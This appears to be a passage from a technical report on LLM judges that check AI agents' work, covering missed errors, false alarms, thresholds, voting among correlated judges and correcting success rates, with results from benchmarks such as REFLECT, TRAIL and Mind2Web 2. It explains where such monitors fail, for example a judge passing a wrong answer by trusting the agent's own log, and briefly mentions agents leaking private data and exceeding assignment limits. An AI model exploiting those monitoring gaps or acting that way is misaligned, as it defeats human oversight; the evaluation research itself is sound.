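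Another option is to keep the strict rule and remove the bad checks. To identify them, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks that failed it, so if three checks fail a report, each gets one-third. This equal split is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory. A check's credit for catches is the sum of its shares over the flawed reports, and its blame for false alarms is the sum over the correct reports. A check is especially valuable if it is the only one to fail some flawed report, since that report would pass without it.

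Splitting doesn't always improve accuracy. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that split an answer into claims with judges that assessed the whole answer using an equivalent rubric. On ASQA, a set of questions with long answers, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate for all four models. On QAMPARI, where answers are long lists, it was 2 to 7 points more accurate. On a third dataset, splitting was at least as accurate for every model.

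### Planted errors in research agents

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) introduces the REFLECT benchmark, which tests how well judges detect errors in this work. A language model created the errors by editing one step of a run or one passage of a report and leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators then checked that the edited version contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Any other flaws in the original appear in both versions.

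The benchmark has 472 pairs of 17 types. Of these, 140 have an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in its report. In one pair about dark matter, the edited agent searches again for an experiment it has already covered instead of moving on to another. In a report on crops, the edit changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. Another edit swaps two citation numbers.

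Fourteen judges scored the two versions of each pair separately, rating several dimensions from 1 to 5 and averaging the ratings. A judge counted as right about a pair if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows six of the judges, including the best in each column.

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
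| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The metric counts a tie as a miss, so a judge can score below 50% without usually preferring the flawed version. Qwen3-32B never scored the original higher on any of the 140 reasoning pairs. A judge that guessed and never tied would have been right on about 70, so Qwen almost certainly gave both versions the same score nearly every time. A tie is still a failure to detect the error, since no pass mark could separate the two versions, but the metric doesn't distinguish it from ranking the flawed version higher. Unlike paired discrimination, the metric also doesn't subtract pairs that the judge ranked the wrong way round, so a judge can get some credit from random variation in its scores.

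Some kinds of error were much easier to detect than others. GPT-5.4 was right on 10 of the 11 pairs in which the agent chose the wrong tool. When the agent cited a source that didn't support its claim or stated a fact found in no source, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on only 52% of the 54 pairs.

Four of the judges also scored just the edited step or passage, and all four did better.

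| Judge | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole text | Report: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

These gains are probably larger than a developer would see in practice, because the test directed the judge to the right place. For reasoning errors, the judge read the earlier steps and then scored a single step, which was always either the edited step or the original version of it. A deployed judge would have to score every step of the run and could raise a false alarm on any sound one. REFLECT doesn't measure how often that would happen.

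Judging one step at a time can also hide errors that depend on the whole run. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by both methods, reading everything worked better for two kinds of error in particular:

- **Shallow reflection.** An agent looking for studies of young men's colour preferences in clothing originally noted that its first search had been too broad and listed better search terms. In the edited version, it merely restated its goal. Nothing in that step is false, but the agent has failed to respond to what it found.
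- **Topical misalignment.** A report on how institutions drive the use of digital technology in Ethiopian universities starts to discuss the design of learning software. The passage sounds relevant until the judge compares it with the question and the rest of the report.

All four judges were better at finding errors in reports when they scored separate quality dimensions than when they gave one overall score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on single passages rose from 23.2% to 56.9%. The effect on reasoning errors was mixed. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 22.9% to 37.1% when it read whole runs, but fell slightly on single steps. Some of the gain may come from having fewer ties, because an average of several scores can take more values than one score from 1 to 10.

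### One judge for each kind of fault

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave a single judge the harder task of finding every error in a run, then locating and categorising each one. Four annotators labelled 841 errors in 148 runs. Most of the runs came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and reasoning, and the rest came from SWE-bench, where agents fix software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench on a measure that requires both the right location and the right category. The models did worse on longer records, and several could not read the longest ones in full.

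Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, divided this work among six judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Two judges assess the quality of the agent's plan and whether the agent followed it, two assess its choice and use of tools, and two look for faulty logic and wasted effort. All six used Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers compared them with TRAIL's single judge on 59 GAIA runs containing 281 errors, which annotators had labelled and rated by impact. The high-impact row in the table is calculated from the other figures.

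| Impact of the error | Errors | Single judge: recall | Six judges: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57 | 23–30% | 81% |
| Medium | 95 | 41–44% | 97% |
| High | 129 | about 75% | 100% |
| All | 281 | 54–55% | 95% |

The ranges cover two versions of the single judge, one with a description of how the agent was built and one without. The description hardly affected how many errors the judge found, but it helped the judge locate them. With it, the single judge identified the right step for 49% of the errors, compared with 86% for the six judges.

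The largest improvements were for low- and medium-impact errors, which fits the idea that a single judge overlooks less conspicuous faults. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the six judges also had instructions tailored to this agent and one or two worked examples from similar runs, and together they read each run six times. In the maths tests by Wang, Singh and colleagues, pooling the errors found in several readings raised recall without splitting the task. A fairer baseline would therefore pool the errors from six readings by the single judge.

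The 95% also depends on how strictly the graders matched flags to errors. Human reviewers counted 96.9% of the errors in the tool-use judge's category as caught, but a stricter automatic grader counted only 78.6%.

A more serious gap is that the study gives no false-alarm rate. It reports precision for each judge, from 0.37 for the plan-quality judge to 0.88 for the tool-use judge, but these figures can be reproduced only by counting the 281 labelled errors and nothing else. For instance, the tool-use judge caught 124 of the 128 errors in its category and flagged 17 of the 153 errors outside it, which gives a precision of 124/141, or 0.88. A "false positive" here is therefore a real error of another kind, and the calculation leaves out any flag on a step where the annotators found nothing wrong.

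Jia and colleagues note that some such flags pointed to genuine errors that the annotators had missed. Without a count of how many flags were correct and how many were mistaken, we can't tell how much extra reviewing the six judges would create. We can't estimate this from whole-run results on TRAIL either, because 144 of the 148 runs contain at least one labelled error, so a judge that flagged every run would have perfect recall and 97% precision.

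### A checklist that trusted the agent's log

Dividing a judgment doesn't give the judge any new evidence. Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Eval Judge*, describe a system from August 2025 that writes its own checklist and looks for evidence on each item. It works in four stages:

1. A language model turns the task into yes-or-no questions, each covering one explicit requirement. A second pass removes questions that are redundant or barely relevant.
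2. The system divides the agent's log, often more than 2,000 lines long, into chunks of 300 tokens and summarises each one. For each question, it finds the most relevant chunks and extracts a snippet as proof.
3. It classifies each question as factual, if answering it takes outside knowledge, or logical, if the log should be enough. Factual questions go to a team of agents that can browse the web. Logical questions that involve code go to the same team, which can run programs, and the rest go to a single model call.
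4. A final model reads the task, the proofs and the answers and gives one verdict. There is no fixed rule for combining the answers.

In one GAIA task, the agent had to name the city where a collection of Vietnamese insect specimens ended up, "without abbreviations". The agent answered "St. Petersburg". The judge answered yes when asked whether the agent had given a city and whether it was the right one, but no when asked whether the name was free of abbreviations. In this case, that single "no" was enough for a final verdict of fail.

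Another task asked the agent to find which author of a 2015 paper comparing pie menus with linear menus had published before, and to give the title of that author's first paper. The agent answered incorrectly, but the judge passed the run because the judge's evidence came from the agent's own log. The judge's designers had deliberately prevented it from solving the task itself, to keep its role separate from the agent's. After this case, they concluded that a judge has to do the task to validate such an answer.

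The judge also sometimes used the agent's plan as proof, and so treated an intended action as a completed one. In a role-playing task about a vampire hunter, the checklist itself was at fault because it included questions the judge could not answer from any log, such as whether the AI agent had travelled to the village.

The published results don't establish that the checklist helped. Bhonsle and colleagues compared their system with a plain GPT-4o judge on 42 GAIA runs and on 38 runs from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. On GAIA, the reported accuracies were 61.9% for their system and 57.1% for the plain judge, a difference of two runs. On BigCodeBench, they were 73.7% and 63.2%, but the plain judge's figure conflicts with the other reported results. The agent succeeded in 28 of the 38 runs, and the plain judge reportedly accepted every success, so its accuracy should be at least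 73.7%. The plain judge also read only the agent's final output, so any real advantage of the checklist system could come from reading the log rather than from splitting the judgment.

### Giving each check its own evidence

An earlier study, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect of evidence more directly. It popularised using an agent to judge other agents. The study introduced DevAI, a set of 55 tasks in which an agent has to develop a small AI application. The tasks have 365 requirements in all, linked by dependencies. For instance, a program can't plot its results correctly until it has loaded the right data. Three experts judged whether three coding agents had met each requirement, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

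Zhuge and colleagues built their judge one component at a time and measured how often it agreed with the experts about the work of OpenHands, one of the coding agents.

| What the judge could do | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Answer a question about each requirement | 65.0% |
| Also map the project's files and how they relate | 76.0% |
| Also read the files | 82.2% |
| Also locate the files relevant to a requirement | 90.4% |
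| Also retrieve passages from the agent's record | 90.2% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the judge find and read the agent's files. Asking about each requirement separately wasn't enough. OpenHands had met about 43% of the requirements when the experts considered each one independently, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with them about 57% of the time.

These results come from one coding agent and 2024 models, but later work also supports letting a judge investigate. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, reports that judges able to act as agents consistently did better than plain model judges.

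One of Zhuge and colleagues' additions, a memory of the judge's earlier verdicts, made the judge worse. They hoped the memory would help with later requirements, but one wrong verdict could lead to a chain of others. Checks that depend on earlier ones need a rule for what happens when an earlier check fails, and *Mind2Web 2* (2025) builds such rules into its rubrics.

*Mind2Web 2* tests agents on 130 web research tasks. Each task's rubric is a tree, with 50 nodes on average and 603 at most. The leaves are simple yes-or-no checks, and each parent node combines the results of the nodes below it. Suppose a user wants five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is a critical node, so if the agent exceeds it, the whole task scores zero. Each piece of furniture is a non-critical node, which adds partial credit only if the piece passes all of its own critical checks.

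In general, if any critical child of a node scores less than 1, the node scores 0. Otherwise its score is the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if there are none. An agent therefore can't make up for failing a critical requirement by meeting many minor ones. Some nodes are also sequential. For example, when an agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the judge doesn't assess the address if the paper is wrong.

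The checks also use evidence beyond the agent's own account. The judge can open the page that the agent cited and compare it with the agent's statement. This reveals an invented link or a misquoted price, though the page itself may be wrong.

A human evaluator examined 720 leaf checks from 30 answers and disagreed with the judge on 35. A developer of the judges reviewed these cases and attributed 27 to mistakes by the evaluator and one to conflicting sources, which left 7 errors by the judge. In four of them, the information was in a collapsed section of a web page that the judge couldn't see. The judge's accuracy of 99% may be slightly too high, because the developer reviewed only the disagreements and would have missed any error that the judge and the evaluator shared. It also reflects more than 1,000 hours of human work building the tasks and rubrics.

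The 99% applies to single checks, not to whole answers. Each answer in the sample had 24 checks on average, so the seven errors could have affected as many as seven of the 30 answers. Across the benchmark, a typical rubric has 34 leaves. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of getting each leaf wrong, it would make at least one mistake on about 29% of answers. Some of these mistakes would not change whether the answer passes, because the answer would fail for another reason.

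## From noticing an error to flagging it: rubrics, thresholds and votes

A judge can describe an error correctly in its explanation and still pass the run. The rubric may have no place to record the error, the judge may deduct too few points, or the program that makes the release decision may never read the judge's scores. A developer who sees only the low recall might buy a stronger model or show the judge more evidence, but neither would fix these faults.

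### Notes that never reached the release check

*Catching One in Five*, published in June 2026, examines a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A program generated the test conversations, and a model judge marked each one pass or fail on three criteria: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release check decided whether the conversation passed.

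In one batch, human reviewers confirmed nine recurring problem patterns, and the paper credits the release check with catching two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none. The samples are small, so the check's true recall could be as high as 55% in the first batch and 14% in the second. Even the two catches are doubtful, because the larger batch includes the conversations in the smaller one and the check gave none of them a failing result. The catches probably came from a separate log of low scores.

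The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. It did not use the judge's scores. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent had responded and the judge had noted a quality problem. The system as a whole therefore caught execution failures but missed quality problems, even those the judge had noted.

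The judge noticed a good deal. It left notes on 125 of 220 conversations.

| What the note describes | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Failed by the release check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Cart contents | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Knowledge or tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart, 113 were filed under "brand voice". The rubric had no criterion for keeping track of the order, respecting the confirmation step, recovering from a misunderstanding or protecting the customer's safety. Half of the 30 problem patterns that reviewers confirmed across all batches belonged to those four areas. Adding the missing criteria would have given the notes better labels, but it would not have changed any verdicts until someone also connected the scores to the release check.

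Connecting them might have swamped the team. Two people independently read 80 of the conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which made 16 different conversations between them, or 20%. The judge left notes on 57% of its 220 conversations. If the 80 are typical, at most about a third of the notes could concern conversations in which either reader saw a defect. Both readers probably missed some defects, so the share of notes that concern defective conversations may be higher. But the study didn't match the notes to the 23 confirmed defects, so the judge's own recall is unknown.

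Some of the misses do look like failures to notice. The study rates the judge's detection by how much of the conversation a reader needs in order to see the problem:

- Detection was "medium" for problems visible in one message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language.
- It was low or very low for problems that depend on earlier messages, such as an item the customer never ordered or a mishandled confirmation.
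- It was close to zero for problems that depend on the whole conversation. In one case, a customer asked for the total for a flat white, asked two questions about coffee and then confirmed "my order". The agent had to remember which order that was.

These ratings are rough and have no counts, and they seem to mix noticing an error with recording it. Confirmation problems are rated "very low" even though most of the judge's notes are about them. The paper suggests showing the judge how the cart and any open proposal change from one message to the next. It predicts that new criteria alone would correct the labels but recover few of the errors that span several messages. It does not include an experiment to test this.

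### Naming an error without penalising it

A judge can also record an error in the right place but give it too little weight. *RealMath-Eval*, which has judges grade high-school students' exam answers, includes two examples. In one, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x in the second line of a solution. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "major error", then gave credit for later steps that followed correctly from the wrong function. It awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. In the other, the judge noted that a student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence and had summed a series incorrectly, but it awarded 10 points where the expert awarded 5. With a pass mark of half the points, the judge would have passed two answers that the expert would have failed.

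Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 of the 224 answers. A review attributed 26 of those cases to disagreement about how serious a mistake was. These were exam answers, not agent runs, but Ghafouri's clinical judges did something similar when they wrote that a value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. If certain errors automatically fail the run, as with the critical nodes in *Mind2Web 2*, the judge doesn't have to decide how serious they are.

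A judge can also flag a faulty run without having noticed what is wrong with it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer relies on a clause that a newer version of the document has replaced. Qwen2.5 14B objected to 62% of these answers and Gemma to 76%, but they objected because the clause was no longer in force in only 33% and 24% of cases, which reversed their ranking. Both judges also objected to many correct answers, so some of their catches were probably luck. The lower figures are approximate, since the program that scored the judges' reasons agreed with a human on only 35 of 50 replies.

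At a release gate, a flag that gives the wrong reason may still be useful, because someone will look at the run. But a reviewer who checks only the stated reason and finds nothing wrong will release the error anyway.

### Choosing a threshold

Many judges return a score or a probability, and the developer flags every run at or above some threshold. Lowering the threshold never removes flags, so recall and the false-alarm rate can only rise or stay the same. At a given prevalence, precision falls whenever the false-alarm rate grows proportionally faster than recall. It usually does, because the newly flagged runs are less suspicious than those already flagged.

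Suppose a judge's suspicion scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct runs and 1.5 for faulty runs.

| Flag scores of at least | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 30% of runs are faulty | Precision if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% | 85% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 76% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 16% | 65% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 54% | 13% |

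All four rows describe the same judge, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. It would seem precise but prone to missing errors to someone who saw only the top row, and too quick to flag errors to someone who saw only the bottom row.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does harm m and a false alarm does harm c, flagging a run is worthwhile when the probability of an error is at least c/(c+m). If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary review, the developer should flag any run whose probability of containing an error is about 5% or higher. This rule works only if the judge's probabilities are accurate.

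A judge that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, set by its model and its instructions. Telling it to fail a run "only if the violation is unambiguous" raises the threshold, and asking whether an action "could lead to" harm lowers it. Changing the model can also move the threshold. When GPT-5.2 replaced the original models in two older web judges, they flagged more of the failed runs but also more of the successful ones. A gain in recall shows better judgment only if the false-alarm rate rose less than it would have if the same gain had come from lowering the threshold alone.

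### Judges that flag too much

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants that store past emails and retrieve them when answering new ones. Such an assistant can include one patient's details in a reply to another. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged whether each reply was unsafe, and a human annotator labelled 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply written with access to memory and one without. The positive class is an unsafe reply, so precision and recall mean the same in the paper as in this report.

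| What the judge had to identify | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies written without memory | 79 | 4 | 35 | 95% | 69% | 5% |
| Unsafe replies written with memory | 175 | 2 | 112 | 99% | 61% | 17% |
| Violations caused by memory | 81 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The last row combines the verdicts on both replies with a search for the unsafe content in the retrieved memory.

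The annotator disagreed with the judge in 159 cases. In 78, the judge had flagged routine office work, and in 31 it cited information that wasn't in the reply. For example, it flagged one reply for supposedly mentioning a patient who appeared only in the retrieved memory. In another 26, it flagged a leak when the assistant gave people their own data, as when a student asked about his own graduation. Of the 112 false alarms on replies written with memory, 110 came from the two synthetic sets of emails. The other two were among 186 replies to real emails from the energy company Enron.

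The judge's recall was lower when it had to name the right kind of violation. Recall was still 98% for breaches of confidentiality but between 75% and 86% for the three other kinds that Al-Tawaha and colleagues report. The 99% therefore includes some unsafe replies that the judge flagged as the wrong kind of violation.

Because the judge over-flags, Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat their violation rates as upper bounds. They argue that the rise in violations over time is real because the judge's mistakes don't depend on how much memory has accumulated. They base this on the kinds of mistake the judge made, not on false-alarm rates measured at different amounts of memory. But the false-alarm rate more than tripled when the judge assessed replies written with memory, which exaggerates the difference between agents with and without it.

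MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had a much worse problem with false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 of its evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure in a chatbot's response. Over six months, the company's evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model didn't confirm 94% of them. The second model could have missed real errors, but an audit of the evaluators on 2,482 synthetic test cases found that only 24 of 4,002 flags were genuine, a precision of 0.6%.

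The team made three changes:

- **Votes.** For most evaluators, the same model judges each case several times, up to five, and the case counts as a failure only if every verdict is a fail.
- **Models.** Each evaluator uses whichever of three models suits it best.
- **Rubrics.** Many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the response, and a single item on a checklist no longer triggers a flag.

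Under the old rubric for flattery, for example, a judge could fail a response for three phrases of praise close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work. Under the new one, the judge should fail a response only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching. If the judge has to count sentence by sentence to reach five, it should pass the response.

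After the changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 were genuine, a precision of 49%. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier precision, because people checked all 88 new flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the original 4,002. That difference may explain why the number of genuine flags rose from 24 to 43 even though the evaluators had become much stricter about what counts as a failure. The new versions may also have found failures that the old ones missed. The team chose the settings using these cases, so precision could be lower on new ones.

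Most of the genuine flags were for obvious faults. The published rates imply that 14 were for cut-off responses and 16 for malformed ones, which leaves 13 genuine flags among the other 58 flags, or 22%. Two evaluators, one for shallow content and one for writing that sounds like AI, had produced 61% of the original flags. Much of the improvement came from no longer flagging responses for style and depth.

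### What an "egregious failure" test can show

To check that the evaluators hadn't become too lenient, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 responses with severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the chatbot comments only on the essay. Eight evaluators missed some of their cases before the changes, and the worst caught 73% of its cases. After the changes, every evaluator caught all of its cases.

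This shows that the evaluators could still catch blatant failures under the stricter standard, but it doesn't measure their recall on subtle errors. Human reviewers removed every borderline case and kept a case only if several model judges also agreed that it was a failure, so the test set can't show which failures models overlook. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say the result isn't an estimate of recall in production. Even for severe failures, a perfect score on 12 cases is consistent with a true recall as low as 74%.

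Raising the threshold can sharply lower recall on subtle errors while barely changing the results of a test that contains only obvious failures. In the earlier bell-curve example, with obvious failures centred on 4 and subtle errors on 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers recall from 99.9% to 98% on obvious failures and from 50% to 16% on subtle errors.

MagicSchool's choice can still be reasonable, because its evaluators run after the fact to guide product changes, and separate moderation handles live conversations. An analyst can learn about a recurring fault from a few clear examples, so missing most of the borderline ones may not matter. It would matter if the evaluators had to stop each individual error.

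### Three ways to count votes

When several judges read the same run, the developer can flag it if any judge objects, if most do or only if all do. Medical researchers combine diagnostic tests by the same rules. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the results for tests that err independently. If each of n judges flags a faulty run with probability r, then

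recall if any objection counts = 1 − (1−r)ⁿ,

recall if all must object = rⁿ.

A majority of three judges flags the run with probability 3r² − 2r³. Replacing r with a single judge's false-alarm rate f gives the overall false-alarm rate under each rule.

The table shows the results of these formulas for three copies of the example judge, with the original mix of 100 obvious failures, 200 subtle errors and 700 correct runs.

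| Rule | Obvious failures flagged | Subtle errors flagged | Correct runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95% | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| Any of three objects | over 99.9% | 49% | 6% | 83% |
| Two of three object | 99% | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| All three object | 86% | 1% | under 0.001% | nearly 100% |

Majority voting halves recall on subtle errors, because each judge is more likely to accept these errors than to flag them, and voting amplifies that tendency. It improves recall only on errors that a single judge catches more than half the time. A panel can therefore score better on every headline metric while missing more of the subtle errors.

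Flagging a run when any judge objects is the only one of the three rules that raises recall on subtle errors. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports that this rule lowers precision in most realistic situations and that requiring unanimity raises it. A compromise is to let a small minority of judges veto a run, which AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* found more robust than majority voting. Requiring unanimity also saves calls, because the system can stop as soon as one judge accepts. MagicSchool's panels need only slightly more than one call for a typical case.

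### When the votes aren't independent

The table assumes that the judges make independent mistakes, but judges often accept the same errors. For two judges with the same recall r, let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts on faulty runs. Then

recall if either objects = r + (1−ρ)·r(1−r),

recall if both must object = r − (1−ρ)·r(1−r).

With ρ = 0, these are the formulas for independent judges. As ρ approaches 1, the effect of the second vote shrinks to zero. When r is 20%, a second independent judge raises recall to 36% if either objection counts, but only to 25% with a correlation of 0.7 and 21% with 0.95. The same formulas apply to false alarms, so correlation also reduces how many the second vote adds. A second judge helps most when it catches different errors from the first but raises its false alarms on the same correct runs.

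In the July 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues, repeated verdicts had correlations in this range, roughly 0.95 for Qwen3 models and 0.7 for MiniMax models. The researchers also took each judge's majority answer on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. To predict the majority's accuracy, they assumed the judge has a different chance of being right on each pair, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and parameters ps and (1−p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is high, s is small, and the judge is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most pairs.

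Qwen3 32B was right 68% of the time on LLMBar. If its votes were independent, the majority of five would be right 81% of the time. The beta model predicts 68.5% if the correlation between votes is 0.7 and 68% if it is 0.95, so dependence cancels nearly the whole gain. The model fits the audit's results well, with a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence.

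The audit's example is Qwen3 1.7B, which was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Since this judge was wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Its accuracy didn't fall because its votes weren't independent, which is also why better judges don't get the gain expected from voting.

MagicSchool's votes were also correlated. Before making its other changes, the team tried requiring three failing verdicts instead of one before any of three of its most important evaluators could raise a flag, and flags fell by about 40%. Three independent votes would have removed almost all false alarms. Under the beta model, a 40% cut corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7, although some of the remaining flags may have been genuine. The team concluded that rubric changes improved precision the most.

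Using different models helps less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also fell short of what independence would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

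n_eff = k / (1 + (k−1)·ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, a panel of any size could provide at most about 2.6 effective votes. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though a developer would need labelled cases to identify that judge. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.7 effective votes.

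Models from different companies were almost as closely correlated (0.39) as models from the same company (0.44), and asking all nine to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Mistakes that one model makes confidently may be especially likely to be shared by other models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three ordinary LLM judges each repeated 80 or 81 of the 84 errors that one decision model had been most confident about.

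Combining different kinds of check can work much better. In Ghafouri's clinical study, a majority vote of the judges missed 13% of the planted errors and the rule-based checker missed 29%. If those misses were independent, the two together would catch 1 − 0.13 × 0.29, or 96%. The checker had little reason to miss the same errors as the judges, and together they caught 97%, slightly more than if their misses were independent.

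## Correcting reported success rates for the judge's mistakes

Even if a judge misses most subtle errors, a developer who knows how often it misses errors and how often it raises false alarms can estimate the agent's true error rate from the share of runs the judge flags. This corrects the average for a set of runs but doesn't identify which runs failed. In the 1,000-run example, the correction would lower the reported success rate from 85% to the true rate of 70%, but the 165 missed errors would still be somewhere among the 851 accepted runs.

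### From a flag rate to an error rate

Suppose a share q of all runs contain an error. The judge flags a share r of those (its recall) and a share f of the correct runs (its false-alarm rate), so its overall flag rate is

p = r·q + f·(1 − q).

Solving for q gives q = (p − f) / (r − f). Since f is one minus specificity, this is the same as

true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

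Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The example judge has a flag rate of 14.9%, a recall of 45% and a specificity of 98%, so the formula gives 0.129 / 0.43 = 30%, which is the true failure rate.

The denominator, recall minus the false-alarm rate, is called Youden's J. It has the same form as paired discrimination. When J is zero, the flag rate does not depend on how many runs are wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate that number.

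An uncorrected flag rate can be too high as well as too low. If fewer than about 3.5% of runs contained errors, the example judge's false alarms would outnumber the errors it missed, and its flag rate would overstate the true error rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false alarms cause most of the bias when violations are rare.

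### When the measured rates no longer apply

The formula works only if the judge's recall and specificity are the same on the new runs as on the runs used to measure them. Suppose the 300 errors become 20 obvious and 280 subtle ones, which lowers the example judge's recall to 25%. The flag rate falls to 8.9%, and a developer who still uses the old recall of 45% estimates a failure rate of 0.069 / 0.43, or about 16%. The failure rate appears to have roughly halved, although only the mix of errors has changed.

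You can't detect this from the flag rate alone. If the agent had instead made 150 errors with the original mix, the flag rate would also have been about 8.5%, and the corrected figure of 15% would have been right. Someone has to label new runs to tell the two situations apart.

Handling obvious failures separately also helps. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, counts the violations that a program can verify and applies the correction only to the judge's verdicts on the rest. If a program catches every obvious failure in the example, the judge's recall on the remaining errors is 20% both before and after the shift, and the correction gives 30% both times. But J is only 0.18 for subtle errors, so this estimate is very uncertain. *ScopeBench* reports its corrected figures only as a sensitivity analysis.

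The formula also breaks down when a judge flags nothing, because it then returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true error rate. *Catching One in Five* applies it to the release check that flagged none of 100 conversations. This check's recall on quality problems was also zero, so if it raised no false alarms either, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The paper concludes that a judge's failure to flag anything can't put a limit on the true error rate, which is right for this check but not for a judge whose recall is known to be above zero. If a judge with a recall of 45% flagged none of 1,000 runs, the error rate would very probably be below 1%.

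If a judge's specificity is unmeasured, the corrected error rate can also be far off. *Catching One in Five* calculates the true error rate when a judge with 20% recall flags 10% of conversations. The rate is 50% if the judge never raises false alarms, but 33% if it flags 5% of correct conversations.

Mistakes in the human labels carry over into the correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that recall measured against imperfect labels measures agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. Suppose the annotators in the example overlook 80 of the 160 subtle errors that the judge misses. The judge's recall then appears to be 61%, and the corrected error rate is 22%, the same rate the annotators found. The paper shows how to adjust for this if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. That independence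 is doubtful for subtle errors, which people and judges can miss for the same reason.

### How many runs to label

Recall and specificity are estimates, and dividing by J magnifies their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance of the corrected error rate:

[p(1−p)/n + q²·r(1−r)/m₁ + (1−q)²·f(1−f)/m₀] / J².

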